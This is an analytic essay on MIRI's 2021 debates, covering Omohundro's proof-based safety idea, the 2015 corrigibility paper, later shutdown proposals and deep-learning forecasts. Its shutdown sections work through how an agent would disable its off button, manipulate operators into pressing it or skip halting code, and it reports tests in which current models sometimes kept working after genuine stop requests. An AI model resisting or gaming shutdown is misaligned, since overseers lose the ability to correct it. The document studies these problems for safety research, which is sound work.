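In the question session earlier that September, Yudkowsky had discussed whether theory could still be used for design. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose work on incentives MIRI's agenda cites, proposed mathematical proof as the best way to constrain AI. He said that Metamath, a library of computer-checked mathematics, already covered roughly an undergraduate degree, that a 500-line program could quickly check all 38,000 of its theorems, and that GPT-f, an early AI for proving theorems, could prove 56% of them.

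Omohundro wanted developers to define safe limits on an AI's behaviour and prove that its software stays within them. Special hardware would check the proof before running the software. The limits would be very strict at first, but an AI could still do useful work within them, such as designing proteins or compiling programs.

Yudkowsky asked whether Omohundro had in mind an AI built 70 years later by completely different methods. His example was MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games without being told the rules. He could not see how anyone would prove a theorem implying that such a system was not trying to harm people, and he asked of the theorem, "What the heck would it say?" The system's workings consist of enormous lists of numbers that nobody can interpret.

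Omohundro answered that proving things about calculations with such numbers is quite practical and typically only doubles the computation needed. An anonymous guest objected that these proofs concern the calculations and not what they mean. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that rounding errors were never going to kill anyone. Omohundro then gave the example of a robot butler that must not leave the house. An engineer can describe the positions of the robot and the walls precisely, so a proof about them would mean something. He thought that most informal arguments for a system's safety could be formalised, perhaps at about five times the length, but he admitted that he didn't yet know how to constrain a system's use of language. That is a large exception, because a butler confined to the house could still persuade its owner to do something harmful.

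AI has since become far better at proving theorems than GPT-f was, which supports one of Omohundro's premises. But this progress doesn't answer Yudkowsky's question, because even a better prover needs a statement to prove.

That question had already come up in 2014, when Soares and Fallenstein asked for a precise statement of the problem an AI has to solve, because nobody could yet write one. In his reply to Omohundro, Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic about applying theory to the systems people were building. Omohundro thought today's neural networks were a sloppy, temporary phase and looked forward to more readable ways of representing knowledge. Yudkowsky told him he was "preaching to the choir", but thought even more readable representations would not be enough. He expected that a machine that had learned them by itself would not label them for human readers, and that they would match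 neither human concepts nor reality exactly. There would still be a gap between what people could prove and what they wanted to be true.

### A new use for an old description

By the four-way test, the description of capable agents is a repetition. In both 2017 and 2021, Yudkowsky expected advanced AIs to look roughly like expected utility maximisers and denied that the theorems determine what such agents want. He also told Ngo that the 2017 essay was one of his earlier attempts to teach the same lesson, and much of what he said about coherence in 2021 matches that essay's conclusion.

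In 2021 Yudkowsky and Soares kept the agenda's conclusion about danger but changed the argument for it. In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein had argued that resources are useful for nearly any goal. Yudkowsky and Soares added the claim that success at hard tasks requires coherence, so people who want a powerful plan will get one that steers hard towards something. They made this claim not only to answer one person's doubts, since Soares set it out at length in his own notes and Yudkowsky had published the mathematical part years before. Both also widened the claim by arguing that plans can be dangerous even when no agent with goals of its own produced them. Yudkowsky argued this in the debate of September 8, and Soares restated it in his notes four days later.

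These exchanges don't replace the older view that designers need theory. An AI can be dangerous for the reasons Yudkowsky gave Ngo, and its designers can still need an account of P(o | a), which nobody has. But the new argument supports the old research programme less than it may seem to, because it gives reasons to expect that a powerful AI will be aimed at something but doesn't show how to aim it.

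## The shutdown problem: from open research question to evidence of difficulty

If nobody knows how to aim a powerful AI, its operators will want to be able to stop it. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong (then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute) asked how to build an AI that has no reason to resist being stopped. Soares and Yudkowsky returned to the problem in 2021, so readers can follow one technical result through both periods.

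### Five requirements for an off switch

A weak program can't act on the default incentive to resist its operators. A more capable one might disable the shutdown code, block the button, talk its programmers out of pressing it or build another AI that has no button. Soares and colleagues looked for a utility function that would meet five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
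2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get anyone else to press it.
4. Any agents it builds, including later versions of itself, also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The third requirement is needed because an AI whose goal is to shut down, but which can't reach its own shutdown button, might do something harmful so that people press it.

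The four authors did not expect anyone to attach such a button to a real AI. They meant it as a small model of correction in general, and they expected their first attempts to "fail in enlightening ways". Still, they thought that if a project could not produce corrigible agents, that was probably reason enough to abandon it.

They rejected two obvious answers early on. One was to penalise the agent for deceiving people or blocking its shutdown button. The agent would look for a way round the penalty, as in Yudkowsky's fable about smiles, and they thought nobody should run a search that does harm if it succeeds. They compared adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The other answer was to leave the agent unsure about its goal. In their example, an agent whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction might try to learn whether opiates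 or stimulants satisfy people more, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

### Paying an agent not to care

Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing its task and 0 for shutting down, and its operators will press the shutdown button with probability 0.5. Disabling the button loses it 1 point. If it leaves the button alone, it can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 points. If it disables the button, it is sure to finish and gets 10 − 1 = 9, so it disables the button.

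Rewarding the agent for shutting down can create the opposite problem, an incentive to get the button pressed. If shutdown is worth 14, leaving the button alone yields 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 14 = 12, but getting someone to press it yields 14 − 1 = 13.

| Value of shutdown | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | −1 |
| 14 | 12 | 9 | 13 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

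With these numbers, any payment between 8 and 12 makes the agent leave the button alone. The easier it is to interfere, the narrower that range becomes. A fixed payment can also become too small. If the agent wins a lottery and its task becomes worth 1,000, a payment of 10 no longer stops it from disabling the button.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already worked on this. He imagined a person sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A very intelligent AI would try to take control of the explosives or the person, which might not be much harder for it than misbehaving unwatched. Armstrong's idea was to make the AI indifferent instead. Soares and colleagues used a version in which the payment adjusts itself:

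U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a), if somebody does

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

U_N measures how well the agent achieves its normal goal, U_S rewards it for shutting down properly, and a is what it does before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. E[U_N | no press, a] is the normal score the agent expects after doing a if nobody presses the button. So f adds the normal score the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the score it expects from shutting down.

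In the example, f is 10 − 0 = 10. If the task becomes worth 1,000, f rises to 1,000 and the agent still gains nothing by disabling the button. Whatever it does, its overall expectation is the same as if nobody were going to press:

E[U | a] = E[U_N | no press, a]

### Why indifference was not enough

An agent that doesn't care about its shutdown button won't maintain it. If the button's wiring is wearing out and a repair would reduce the agent's utility by 0.1, the agent expects 9.9 with the repair and 10 without it, so it lets the wiring fail. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent won't give up any utility, however little, to preserve its shutdown behaviour.

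Punishing the agent doesn't help either. "Corrigibility" describes an agent that writes the software for heavy construction machinery. Suppose U_S is 0 if the machines halt when someone presses the button and −1,000 if they carry on, and that writing the halting code lowers the agent's utility without a press from 10 to 9.9. If the agent omits the code, the compensation f is 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, so after a press it gets −1,000 + 1,010 = 10. If it includes the code, it gets 0 + 9.9 = 9.9. The compensation cancels the punishment, so the agent leaves the code out.

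The agent also has a reason to arrange for the button to be pressed when it has bad luck. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, it expects 10, because its calculation considers only the cases without a press, and in those the coin landed heads. It would give up almost 5 to have the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin. Soares and colleagues called this managing the news, a phrase they took from the philosopher David Lewis. An agent that can't build an arm might commit itself to doing damage after bad luck, so that its operators press the button.

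They thought counterfactual reasoning might fix this second fault. In one later proposal, the agent calculates what it would get if something forced the shutdown signal off and what it would get if something forced it on, then maximises the sum. It gains nothing from using the arm, because the coin is fair in both calculations. It also writes the halting code, since 9.9 + 0 is more than 10 − 1,000. But how much it will devote to shutting down safely depends on the scale its designers choose for U_S. And because both calculations treat the signal as forced, the agent still has no reason to repair the wire that carries the signal from the button.

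Part of the difficulty is that the fourth and fifth requirements seem to conflict. An agent that behaves exactly as it would without a button, as the fifth seems to require, will use no resources to meet the fourth. Soares and colleagues noticed this tension and did not know how much an agent should use for that purpose. An agent told to preserve the button no matter what could waste vast resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

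MIRI announced the paper in October 2014 with an abstract that calls the problem "wide-open". Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the method as "a research avenue" for designing an off switch that an AI would want to keep even if it could rewrite itself.

### What Yudkowsky concluded from the failures

In the question session of early September 2021, Yudkowsky called corrigibility "anti-natural". He said it is incredibly hard for an agent that plans coherently to be willing to let someone shut it off without also having a reason to manipulate them into doing so. This is the problem of choosing between 0 and 14 in the example above. He praised Armstrong's work on the shutdown problem for illustrating why corrigibility is hard, and said that as far as he knew the problem was "still resisting all attempts at solution".

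He also explained why he didn't expect training to prevent this. Suppose developers train a young AI to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 in a few special contexts, then make it far more capable. He expected it to work out the right answer from the rest of arithmetic, because its general methods of reasoning would extend further than the trained exceptions. He thought training an AI not to manipulate people would fail similarly.

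On September 12, in his reply to Soares's laser analogy, he went further and said that corrigibility conflicts with the nature of anything that produces powerful plans, and that this conflict is more than a weak default. He said workshop participants had spent several days proposing increasingly complicated systems that would let their operators shut them down without steering the operators into doing so, and every proposal had failed. People outside MIRI sometimes published solutions, he added, but MIRI had already considered and dismissed them as "trivially failing to scale to powerful agents".

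In November, Yudkowsky gave an example of the kind of solution he meant, in which a system learns only from reinforcement in situations it has already encountered and can't imagine new ones. If its trainers leave shutdowns out of its updates, it never learns to avoid them. His objection is sound, since an AI that can plan may foresee a shutdown it has never experienced. But the objection may not apply to every outside proposal, and he didn't go through the others.

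The 2015 paper gives his inference some support. It predicted that preventing an intelligent agent's default incentives to deceive or manipulate its programmers would be difficult in whatever framework researchers ended up using. The clash between the fourth and fifth requirements also extends beyond one failed attempt, because it affects any agent that acts exactly as if it had no button.

But the theorems cover only a narrow class of agents, which maximise expected utility, act twice and use a utility function built from two others. Soares and colleagues thought that no simple combination of this kind might work, and that a solution might mean abandoning utility maximisation altogether. They also thought it quite likely that people would eventually describe corrigible reasoning in a framework that looked nothing like theirs. So they were hardly offering their framework's failures as evidence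 about every possible planner.

The workshop is stronger evidence of difficulty if the attempts were varied. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a fairly simple solution exists, and that each serious attempt would have a 10% chance of finding it if it did. After 20 independent failures, the probability that a solution exists drops to about 11%. If the 20 attempts were variations on two ideas, it drops only to about 45%. Yudkowsky didn't describe the attempts, so readers can't tell which case is closer.

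Yudkowsky thought people would not find a way to build corrigible AI in time, but he did not claim it was impossible. He told Ngo that his model of intelligence rules out very little, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. Several days of failure by capable researchers is reasonable evidence that people won't find the method in time. It is much weaker evidence that corrigibility conflicts with effective planning as such, because the researchers would have failed in the same way if expected utility were simply the wrong tool for the job. The case for that conflict has to rest mostly on the argument that planning well requires coherence.

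### Ngo's suggestion that developers could train obedience

On September 5, Ngo had proposed a much simpler approach, rewarding obedience across a large amount of training data. He thought something like obedience was as plausible a rough goal for a mind as making paperclips, and he expected the training to make it a constraint about as strong as the human survival instinct. People sometimes override that instinct, but he considered a constraint of that strength a pretty good starting point.

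Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo meant an instinct as strong as the human instinct to maximise genetic fitness. People have no such instinct, although evolution selected their ancestors only for fitness. Ngo replied that those ancestors couldn't understand the concept of fitness, so it makes sense that evolution didn't make them pursue it directly. Yudkowsky answered that hard optimisation tends to produce things that correlate with the target in training, rather than the target itself. He added that a desire for paperclips would be easier to train than obedience, even if developers could instil simple desires perfectly.

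His reason was that the world is complicated. An agent with a simple goal can observe the complications and work out what to do, whereas a book of regulations has to list a response to each one. This is a good argument against replacing goals with rules, and Ngo agreed with it, but he explained that he was asking about high-level goals. He saw no reason why goals about outcomes should be more natural than goals about how to behave. Tallinn commented the next day that people rightly prefer others to follow rules because this makes them easier to trust, and are happy to accept some loss of competence in return.

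By then it was 11:30 p.m. for Ngo, and Yudkowsky suggested that they resume later by discussing why he thought obedience was unnatural compared with paperclips. When they met again on September 8, Ngo proposed starting with something else, and they spent the day discussing consequentialism.

Yudkowsky might have replied with an argument from the shutdown problem. An agent that maximises its record of obedience has a reason to get people to give it easy orders, just as an agent that gets 14 for shutting down has a reason to get someone to press the button. But Ngo had compared obedience to an instinct, and few people arrange their whole lives to maximise their chance of survival. Ngo's proposal works only if trained AIs still hold their goals in this looser way when they become very capable, which Yudkowsky doubted.

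### Later proposals

One family of proposals makes the AI uncertain about what people want, so that an order to stop gives it useful information. Suppose an AI thinks its plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of doing harm worth −20. The plan's expected value is 1, so the AI goes ahead. Its operator always presses the shutdown button if the plan is harmful, and presses it by mistake 5% of the time if it isn't. After a press, the AI should think the plan is about 90% likely to be harmful. The expected value of continuing falls to about −17, so the AI chooses to stop.

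This works only if the order gives the AI new information. Carey (2017) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the incentive to obey can disappear if programmers make a mistake in specifying which goals the AI should consider possible. If the AI above had given the harmful case a probability of zero, no order could change its mind. In his discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky raised a related problem that he called fully updated deference. Once an AI has learned everything it thinks it can from people, their objections no longer give it a reason to stop.

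A second approach gives up the third requirement. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) proposed building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such an AI has less reason to gather power, and if it unexpectedly becomes able to reach its off switch, its shutdown warns the developers that it has acquired a dangerous ability. The obvious danger, which Soares and colleagues had described, is that the AI will threaten or manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that developers can overcome this.

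Thornley uses the gap he found in the coherence theorems to suggest training agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length, where a run lasts until shutdown. Such an agent would rather do more work in an hour than less, but has no preference between running for an hour and running for a day. As with the jobs in Lisbon and Oslo, adding a small bonus to one option doesn't make the agent prefer it. The agent compares its options one length at a time, and rejects any option that does worse at some length and no better at any other.

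In the worked example, leaving the button alone gives this agent 10 if it keeps running and 0 if it shuts down. Trying to disable the button gives it 9 if it keeps running and −1 if it shuts down anyway, which is worse in both cases, so it leaves the button alone. The agent from 2015 disabled the button because this made the longer run more likely, and Thornley's agent gives no weight to that. His argument excludes interference only when interfering lowers these values. By the same arithmetic, the agent won't give up 0.1 to repair the wiring unless its designers also make it value a working button in runs of every length, so the fourth requirement is still difficult.

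John Wentworth and David Lorell thought that agents like this would not keep their incomplete preferences. In *Why Not Subagents?*, which develops an argument by Soares, they treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a change. Suppose one member would gain 5 from one trade and the other would lose 1, while a second trade, equally likely to come up, does the reverse. Each member would veto the trade that makes it worse off. If they agree in advance to allow both, each can expect to gain 2. After enough agreements like this, the committee acts as if it had a single, complete set of preferences.

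*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* contains theorems meant to show that such agents can avoid strictly dominated strategies without completing their preferences. Even if that is right, an agent might still choose early between a longer and a shorter run and then behave as though it had wanted that length all along. If it settled on the longer run, that would count against the method. Thornley thinks his rule of comparing options one length at a time prevents this behavior from doing harm.

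In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects to both Thornley's account of the problem and his proposed solution. Thornley had proved that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if its shutdown button isn't pressed will reliably prevent the button from being pressed. One condition is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, who would like to eat something off the ground but drops it when told to. An AI that cares about people's wishes may likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. An urgent request is also a sign that something terrible may happen if the AI keeps running.

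This shows that the theorem alone doesn't make shutdown difficult. But this reasoning relies on the AI caring about people's wishes, or at least about the harm they are warning it about, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubted that training would reliably produce either. So the disagreement is about what training does, which the theorem can't settle.

Thorstad's other objection concerns performance. He describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents to collect coins on a grid where pressing a button changes how long the game lasts. They discounted rewards for games of the same length, which encourages an agent to vary the length. They measured the result by

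Neutrality = −Σ P(l) × log₂ P(l)

where P(l) is the probability that a game lasts l steps. With two possible lengths, an agent scores 1 if it chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The agents came close to the best possible score, and also collected nearly as many coins as they could in games of each length. But suppose the short game offers 1 coin and the long one 100. An ordinary agent plays the long game and gets 100, while a perfectly neutral agent averages 50.5. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this cost. It may be worth paying in an AI that could do great harm by prolonging its own run, though it would be a nuisance in a robot that needs to recharge.

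Some researchers now combine these approaches. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a person who sends a robot their preferences along with any command to shut down. Utilities are non-Archimedean if one value can outrank any amount of another. Giving shutdown that rank would make an agent willing to give up other things for the repair, but it would also risk the endless rechecking that Soares and colleagues warned about.

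### What current models do when someone tells them to stop

Tests in 2025 and 2026 suggest that leading models usually accept shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), a paper Thornley co-wrote, tested models by inserting requests to stop into records of unfinished tasks and giving the models a way to check who had sent them. The models mostly complied, but none did so in every scenario. Some carried on even after confirming that a request was genuine, often to finish the work. In earlier tests that Thorstad discusses, researchers found that clearer instructions could remove much of the resistance.

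These results favour Ngo somewhat, because developers have evidently trained a good deal of obedience into these systems without solving the shutdown problem in MIRI's sense. But the results mostly concern the first of the five requirements. A model that stops when asked might still have acted earlier to keep anyone from asking. Biyani and colleagues also found that models which readily obeyed genuine requests were often easy to stop with fake ones when the means of checking requests was removed. The 2015 list omits this difficulty because it assumes that only the right people can press the button.

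### How far the 2021 statements go beyond the paper

By the four-way test, MIRI's researchers repeated the 2015 paper's claims that most goals give a capable agent a reason to resist shutdown and that nobody knows how to remove that reason without creating another problem. Yudkowsky's remark about agents that manipulate people into shutting them down closely matches the paper's second and third requirements.

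The 2021 conversations also gave a new reason to expect the problem to stay hard. In 2015 the failures were meant to suggest what to try next. By 2021 Yudkowsky was citing them, and later ones, as evidence about planning itself, and using them as exercises for people who hadn't yet seen this. This widened the claim from agents that maximise a particular kind of utility function to anything that plans well enough to matter. He didn't replace the earlier view, because a problem can be open and also very unlikely to be solved in time, and the 2015 paper had already predicted difficulty in any framework. But the wider claim depends on the argument about coherent plans, because the 2015 theorems don't cover an agent like Thornley's, which has no utility function.

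## Deep learning: what MIRI expected before and during 2021

Arguments about idealised agents matter to safety only if the AI that companies build resembles those agents closely enough. Shimi complained that MIRI carried on through every big advance in deep learning. The early texts don't support the explanation this suggests, that MIRI's researchers bet against neural networks, lost, and then had to fit their old case to the winning method. Yudkowsky did misjudge how AI would get better, though, and he admitted it.

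### Neural networks in the earlier texts

In *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, Soares and Fallenstein said they chose problems that would face "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system". Nobody had a working design for a smarter-than-human system, and they thought it "difficult if not impossible" to begin most of the work of aligning one without a design. They did not know how advanced AI would work, but the same problems were supposed to arise if it came from neural networks. This claim is bolder than a bet against deep learning because it has to hold for whichever method succeeds, and it is harder to refute because the success of one method is no evidence against it.

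In July 2016 MIRI published a second agenda, for the case in which advanced AI resembles machine learning. Taylor and colleagues asked which design principles would keep learning systems aligned with their operators as they grew more intelligent and autonomous. In a talk that year, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor called it "plausible" that AGI would share many qualities with the machine learning of the time, and presented the work as a new project.

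The agenda has eight topics. MIRI's announcement grouped the first three as ways to make AI safer by reducing its autonomy. They concern act-based agents, hypothetical systems that go by what their users want in the short term. One of these topics is how to train a system to detect when its training has left a question open. For example, if every dog in the training photographs is outdoors and every cat is indoors, a rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background both fit the photographs perfectly, but they classify a dog on a sofa differently. Taylor and her co-authors wanted a system that would detect this ambiguity and tell someone instead of picking a rule. Other topics, such as how to remove an AI's incentive to resist correction, were closer to the older agenda. The announcement also explained how the work related to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an agenda that Dario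 Amodei and Chris Olah had led at Google Brain.

MIRI's researchers were therefore not assuming that deep learning would fail. In 2017 Taylor described their worry that dangerous reasoning would arise in subsystems nobody had designed, which is hard to make sense of without something like neural networks. In October 2017 Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that DeepMind's newest Go program supported his side of his debate with Hanson, because a fairly simple network had surpassed centuries of human Go knowledge in a few days of playing against itself.

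Still, "plausible" is a weak word, and in 2021 Yudkowsky told Ngo that his views had shifted a lot because of AlphaZero and "the entire deep learning revolution", which suggests he had not expected them.

### Shallow patterns and deep ones

GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, learned to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Yudkowsky thought it counted against Hanson's expectation that developers would train AI separately for many domains, with little carrying over between them. It also surprised Yudkowsky, because it was simpler in design and more general than he had argued such a system could be. But he didn't think it was general in the way people are. He told Ngo that it worked through an interaction between "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns".

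Yudkowsky called a pattern deep if it solves many problems because they share a structure. Anyone who learns to drive a red car, for example, can drive a blue one. Developers could in principle build a system that drives only red cars, but the first good driver that training finds will handle both. Yudkowsky thought people badly underestimate how much tasks have in common even when they are less alike than these. Natural selection rewarded humans for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, and brains that did those things well enough could also build nuclear power plants, which selection had never rewarded.

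Yudkowsky and Ngo agreed that someone could test whether a system had learned only shallow patterns by showing it an example slightly outside its training data and seeing whether it failed. Yudkowsky began to say that GPT-4 might learn to multiply 27 by 18 without being able to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. He stopped because Codex, OpenAI's program-writing model, had already shown that these two abilities were "kinda awfully proximal", so his example of shallowness was out of date.

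Ngo doubted that there was a sharp line. He argued that a network has to start understanding patterns at a higher level of abstraction to memorise more and more of them, and so it gradually builds a model of the world. Yudkowsky replied that someone could accept this and still doubt that GPT-like networks would get deep enough, since older kinds of network had struggled with patterns that GPT-3 managed easily.

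He called making the same kind of network ever bigger "Stack More Layers". He suspected that this alone would not produce AGI, and that systems built differently would end the world before any successor to GPT-3 approached superintelligence, but he said he could be wrong.

### A dial that adds search

Yudkowsky's favourite contrast with GPT-3 was DeepMind's MuZero. MuZero searches through simulated continuations of the game before each move, and letting it search further can improve its play without new training. GPT-3 used a fixed amount of computation per word, and simply running it for longer could not deepen its reasoning.

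Yudkowsky expected the system that kills everyone to be one that somebody could "crank up". When Ngo asked what that meant, he answered that it meant running the system "with larger bounds on the for loops", so that it repeats its calculations more times on more chips. In the question session he argued that AGI would probably look more like MuZero than GPT-3, because GPT-3 doesn't scale this way. So he paid close attention to EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero that learned Atari games from relatively little play and scored about 2.7 times the previous best on average. Shah didn't find the jump especially strange, while Yudkowsky wanted to know how much more play the previous record-holder would have needed to catch up.

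The dial matters for safety because one project might keep its system at a level it can control, while anyone who steals a copy can turn the dial up. The dial also makes tests less useful, as Yudkowsky illustrates with a comparison to two barrels of balls.

This is hard to score as a forecast, though, because Yudkowsky refused on principle to say publicly what GPT-3 lacked, and almost anything developers later added to a language model could count as the missing piece.

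### Progress without self-improvement

On September 14 Ngo argued that a powerful abstraction had already misled Yudkowsky once. Yudkowsky's early writing relied heavily on recursive self-improvement, but AI then gained its abilities in a more mundane way, as people ran larger networks on more chips. Ngo suspected that consequentialism might mislead him too. Both men agreed that highly consequentialist AI would be very dangerous, but Ngo thought consequentialism might matter less than Yudkowsky expected in the years before such AI arrives, when people would be dealing with messier systems.

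Yudkowsky accepted the facts, and had already told his guests in the question session that he could now imagine a system reaching somewhat beyond human level without self-improvement or the other "old tricks that I thought would be necessary". He therefore found it more plausible that AI would stay for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence, though he wasn't sure this would help.

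Yudkowsky did not accept Ngo's diagnosis. He compared his theory of self-improvement to a company's analysis of whether its software will cope with a million users. If the company folds because it can't hire programmers, the analysis may still have been good. In the same way, he said, people who make progress by throwing 10,000 of Google's AI chips at a problem have found another way to get powerful AI, which doesn't expose a flaw in his theory. He had made "a correct argument about the wrong subject matter", and he blamed this on having spent his effort answering Hanson, who thought progress would be slow, instead of asking how it might be faster than his own theory implied.

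Ngo thought the distinction was mostly semantic, but he refined his objection. He argued that anyone who uses such an argument to make a forecast also assumes that nothing else will make it irrelevant, and that the argument is wrong once that assumption is included. Yudkowsky agreed, and said people should learn to state such assumptions explicitly. Ngo then applied the point to 2021. He argued that the argument from consequentialism to extinction needs the same assumption, and that someone who had known in 2008 that a revolution in AI was coming should have trusted the forecast about self-improvement less, even without knowing what the revolution would be.

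Yudkowsky granted that another surprising revolution before AGI was quite possible, but he saw no reason to expect it to rescue people at this particular point. He compared that expectation to hoping to win the lottery because the first ball came up 37.

Ngo seems right that the episode should lower everyone's confidence, including Yudkowsky's, in forecasts of this type. But the last surprise brought powerful AI sooner and with less understanding of it, and Ngo's argument gives no reason to think the next one is more likely to be pleasant.

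Later in the same exchange, Yudkowsky said he had always meant self-improvement as the way a sufficiently advanced AGI would go much further, never as the way AI would reach human-level generality. This fits only loosely with his remark about the old tricks he had thought necessary. The two are consistent if he meant that the tricks were necessary for surpassing people, not for matching them, but someone who read only the later statement would not guess that he had given up any of his earlier view. He still expected a sufficiently smart AGI to improve itself very rapidly if people lost control of it.

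### Ngo's capable AI with little drive

Ngo used "agentic" to describe, roughly, a system with large-scale motivations that it can pursue for a long time. He pointed out that GPT-3 could reason about many things while being hardly agentic at all, and he took this as some evidence that reasoning can be separated from pursuing goals in the world more easily than Yudkowsky believed.

Ngo had an explanation for why scientific ability and power-seeking go together in people. Humans evolved under pressure to survive, in societies that rewarded those who gained power. Genes can carry very little knowledge, so each child has to relearn most of what its parents knew, which favours brains that can learn almost anything. Training a network on mathematics or physics puts much less pressure on it to seek power, and optimises it for science far more than evolution optimised brains. Ngo therefore expected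 it to be much easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one that is equally good at taking over the world.

Yudkowsky agreed with each of these facts about evolution and, broadly, with the conclusion. But he thought Ngo would keep overestimating the gap until he knew what the two tasks have in common. Making up hypotheses about the world requires a model of the world, and designing an experiment is already planning, because it means searching for a set-up whose consequences will distinguish between the hypotheses.

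Ngo then described an AI scientist that runs experiments well for hours or days but loses track of what it is doing after a week or a month, because nobody trained it to remember things for that long. Yudkowsky counted limits like this among the sensible precautions, though he didn't think they would be enough to ensure safety. He also mentioned Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he recalled, was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then handled about 4,000. He would not be surprised by another tenfold increase.

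This proposal has fared badly, mainly because customers want AI that can finish long jobs, and companies train for that. Ngo may still be right about a system that nobody trains to persist, but companies have little reason to build one.

### Christiano's gradual scaling

Christiano had predicted in "Takeoff Speeds" that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, because 1.19⁴ ≈ 2. The world would then be very strange, and everyone would notice before anything stranger happened. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

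Christiano argued that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will have a slightly worse one, which would already transform the economy. Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse AI would come first, but not that it would therefore transform the economy. To show that something slightly worse can achieve far less, he asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, and he noted that chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's design but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

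Christiano had answered the point about chimpanzees in advance. He argued that evolution didn't select them for usefulness, whereas people will build AI to be useful, and whatever many people are working to improve tends to improve steadily. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance, since it shows only that the two cases differ and then assumes smooth progress by default. Shulman defended that assumption because he thought that a single secret algorithm producing a huge leap, just as AI was starting to speed up its own development, would be a "separate, additional miracle".

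The gradual progress Christiano expected could still be rapid. In a later comment, he guessed that AI's efficiency was doubling about once a year with people doing the research, and that it would double about every six months once AI did most of the work. After that he expected roughly hyperbolic growth. If each doubling took half as long as the one before (6 months, 3, 1.5 and so on), any number of doublings would fit within a year. He also put about 30% on a fast takeoff by his own economic measure.

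Cotra tried to turn this into a bet on whether more than a certain number of chosen performance measures would break upward from their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky was reluctant because he also expected a measurable trend to continue, at least the next time someone checked. The forecasts about economic growth differ mostly in what happens shortly before the end, so nobody can score them yet.

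### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano did manage to agree on one bet, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the best school students in the world get six problems. In November 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus gave about an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025. Yudkowsky doubled this and said at least 16%. Christiano began at 4%. Then he went through ten years of problems, found them more manageable for a machine than he remembered, and moved up to 8%. He published the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*:

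| | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 | below 8% | above 16% |
| Solving the hardest problem at any of them | below 4% | no figure |

Christiano worked out in advance how much credit each man would deserve. Taking the odds as 8% and 16%, a gold medal was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view, and the lack of one was slightly more likely on Christiano's:

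log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky, if an AI wins gold

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits for Christiano, if none does

Someone who had trusted them equally would then give Yudkowsky's view about 67% weight after a gold medal, or Christiano's about 52% after four years without one. Christiano soon added that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, so people could reasonably shift their views less.

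In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad, and Yudkowsky won his bet with Christiano. The terms had been somewhat unclear because the deadline in early remarks was the end of 2025, while the bet itself was about AI built before that year's contest, as Christiano had explained on the page of a betting market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. According to a comment under Christiano's original post, the market resolved to yes and he confirmed it.

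Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem held up. In 2025, both companies' systems solved five problems and failed on the sixth. In 2024, a DeepMind system had solved the sixth problem but not the third. Under Christiano's rules, the third counted as the hardest that year because it was combinatorics and the sixth was algebra.

The bet tested how surprised each man should be by rapid progress in one neglected field. Even Yudkowsky put the probability of success below 50%, so both expected too little. Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he also said the bet had little bearing on the deep facts about intelligence they disagreed over, because both were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. He added that there was hardly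 any trend to extrapolate, and that too few people had worked on the problem for the result to show whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. He had wanted a larger set of bets. The two men also made no bet on whether anyone needs a theory of agents.

### Theorem-proving as evidence

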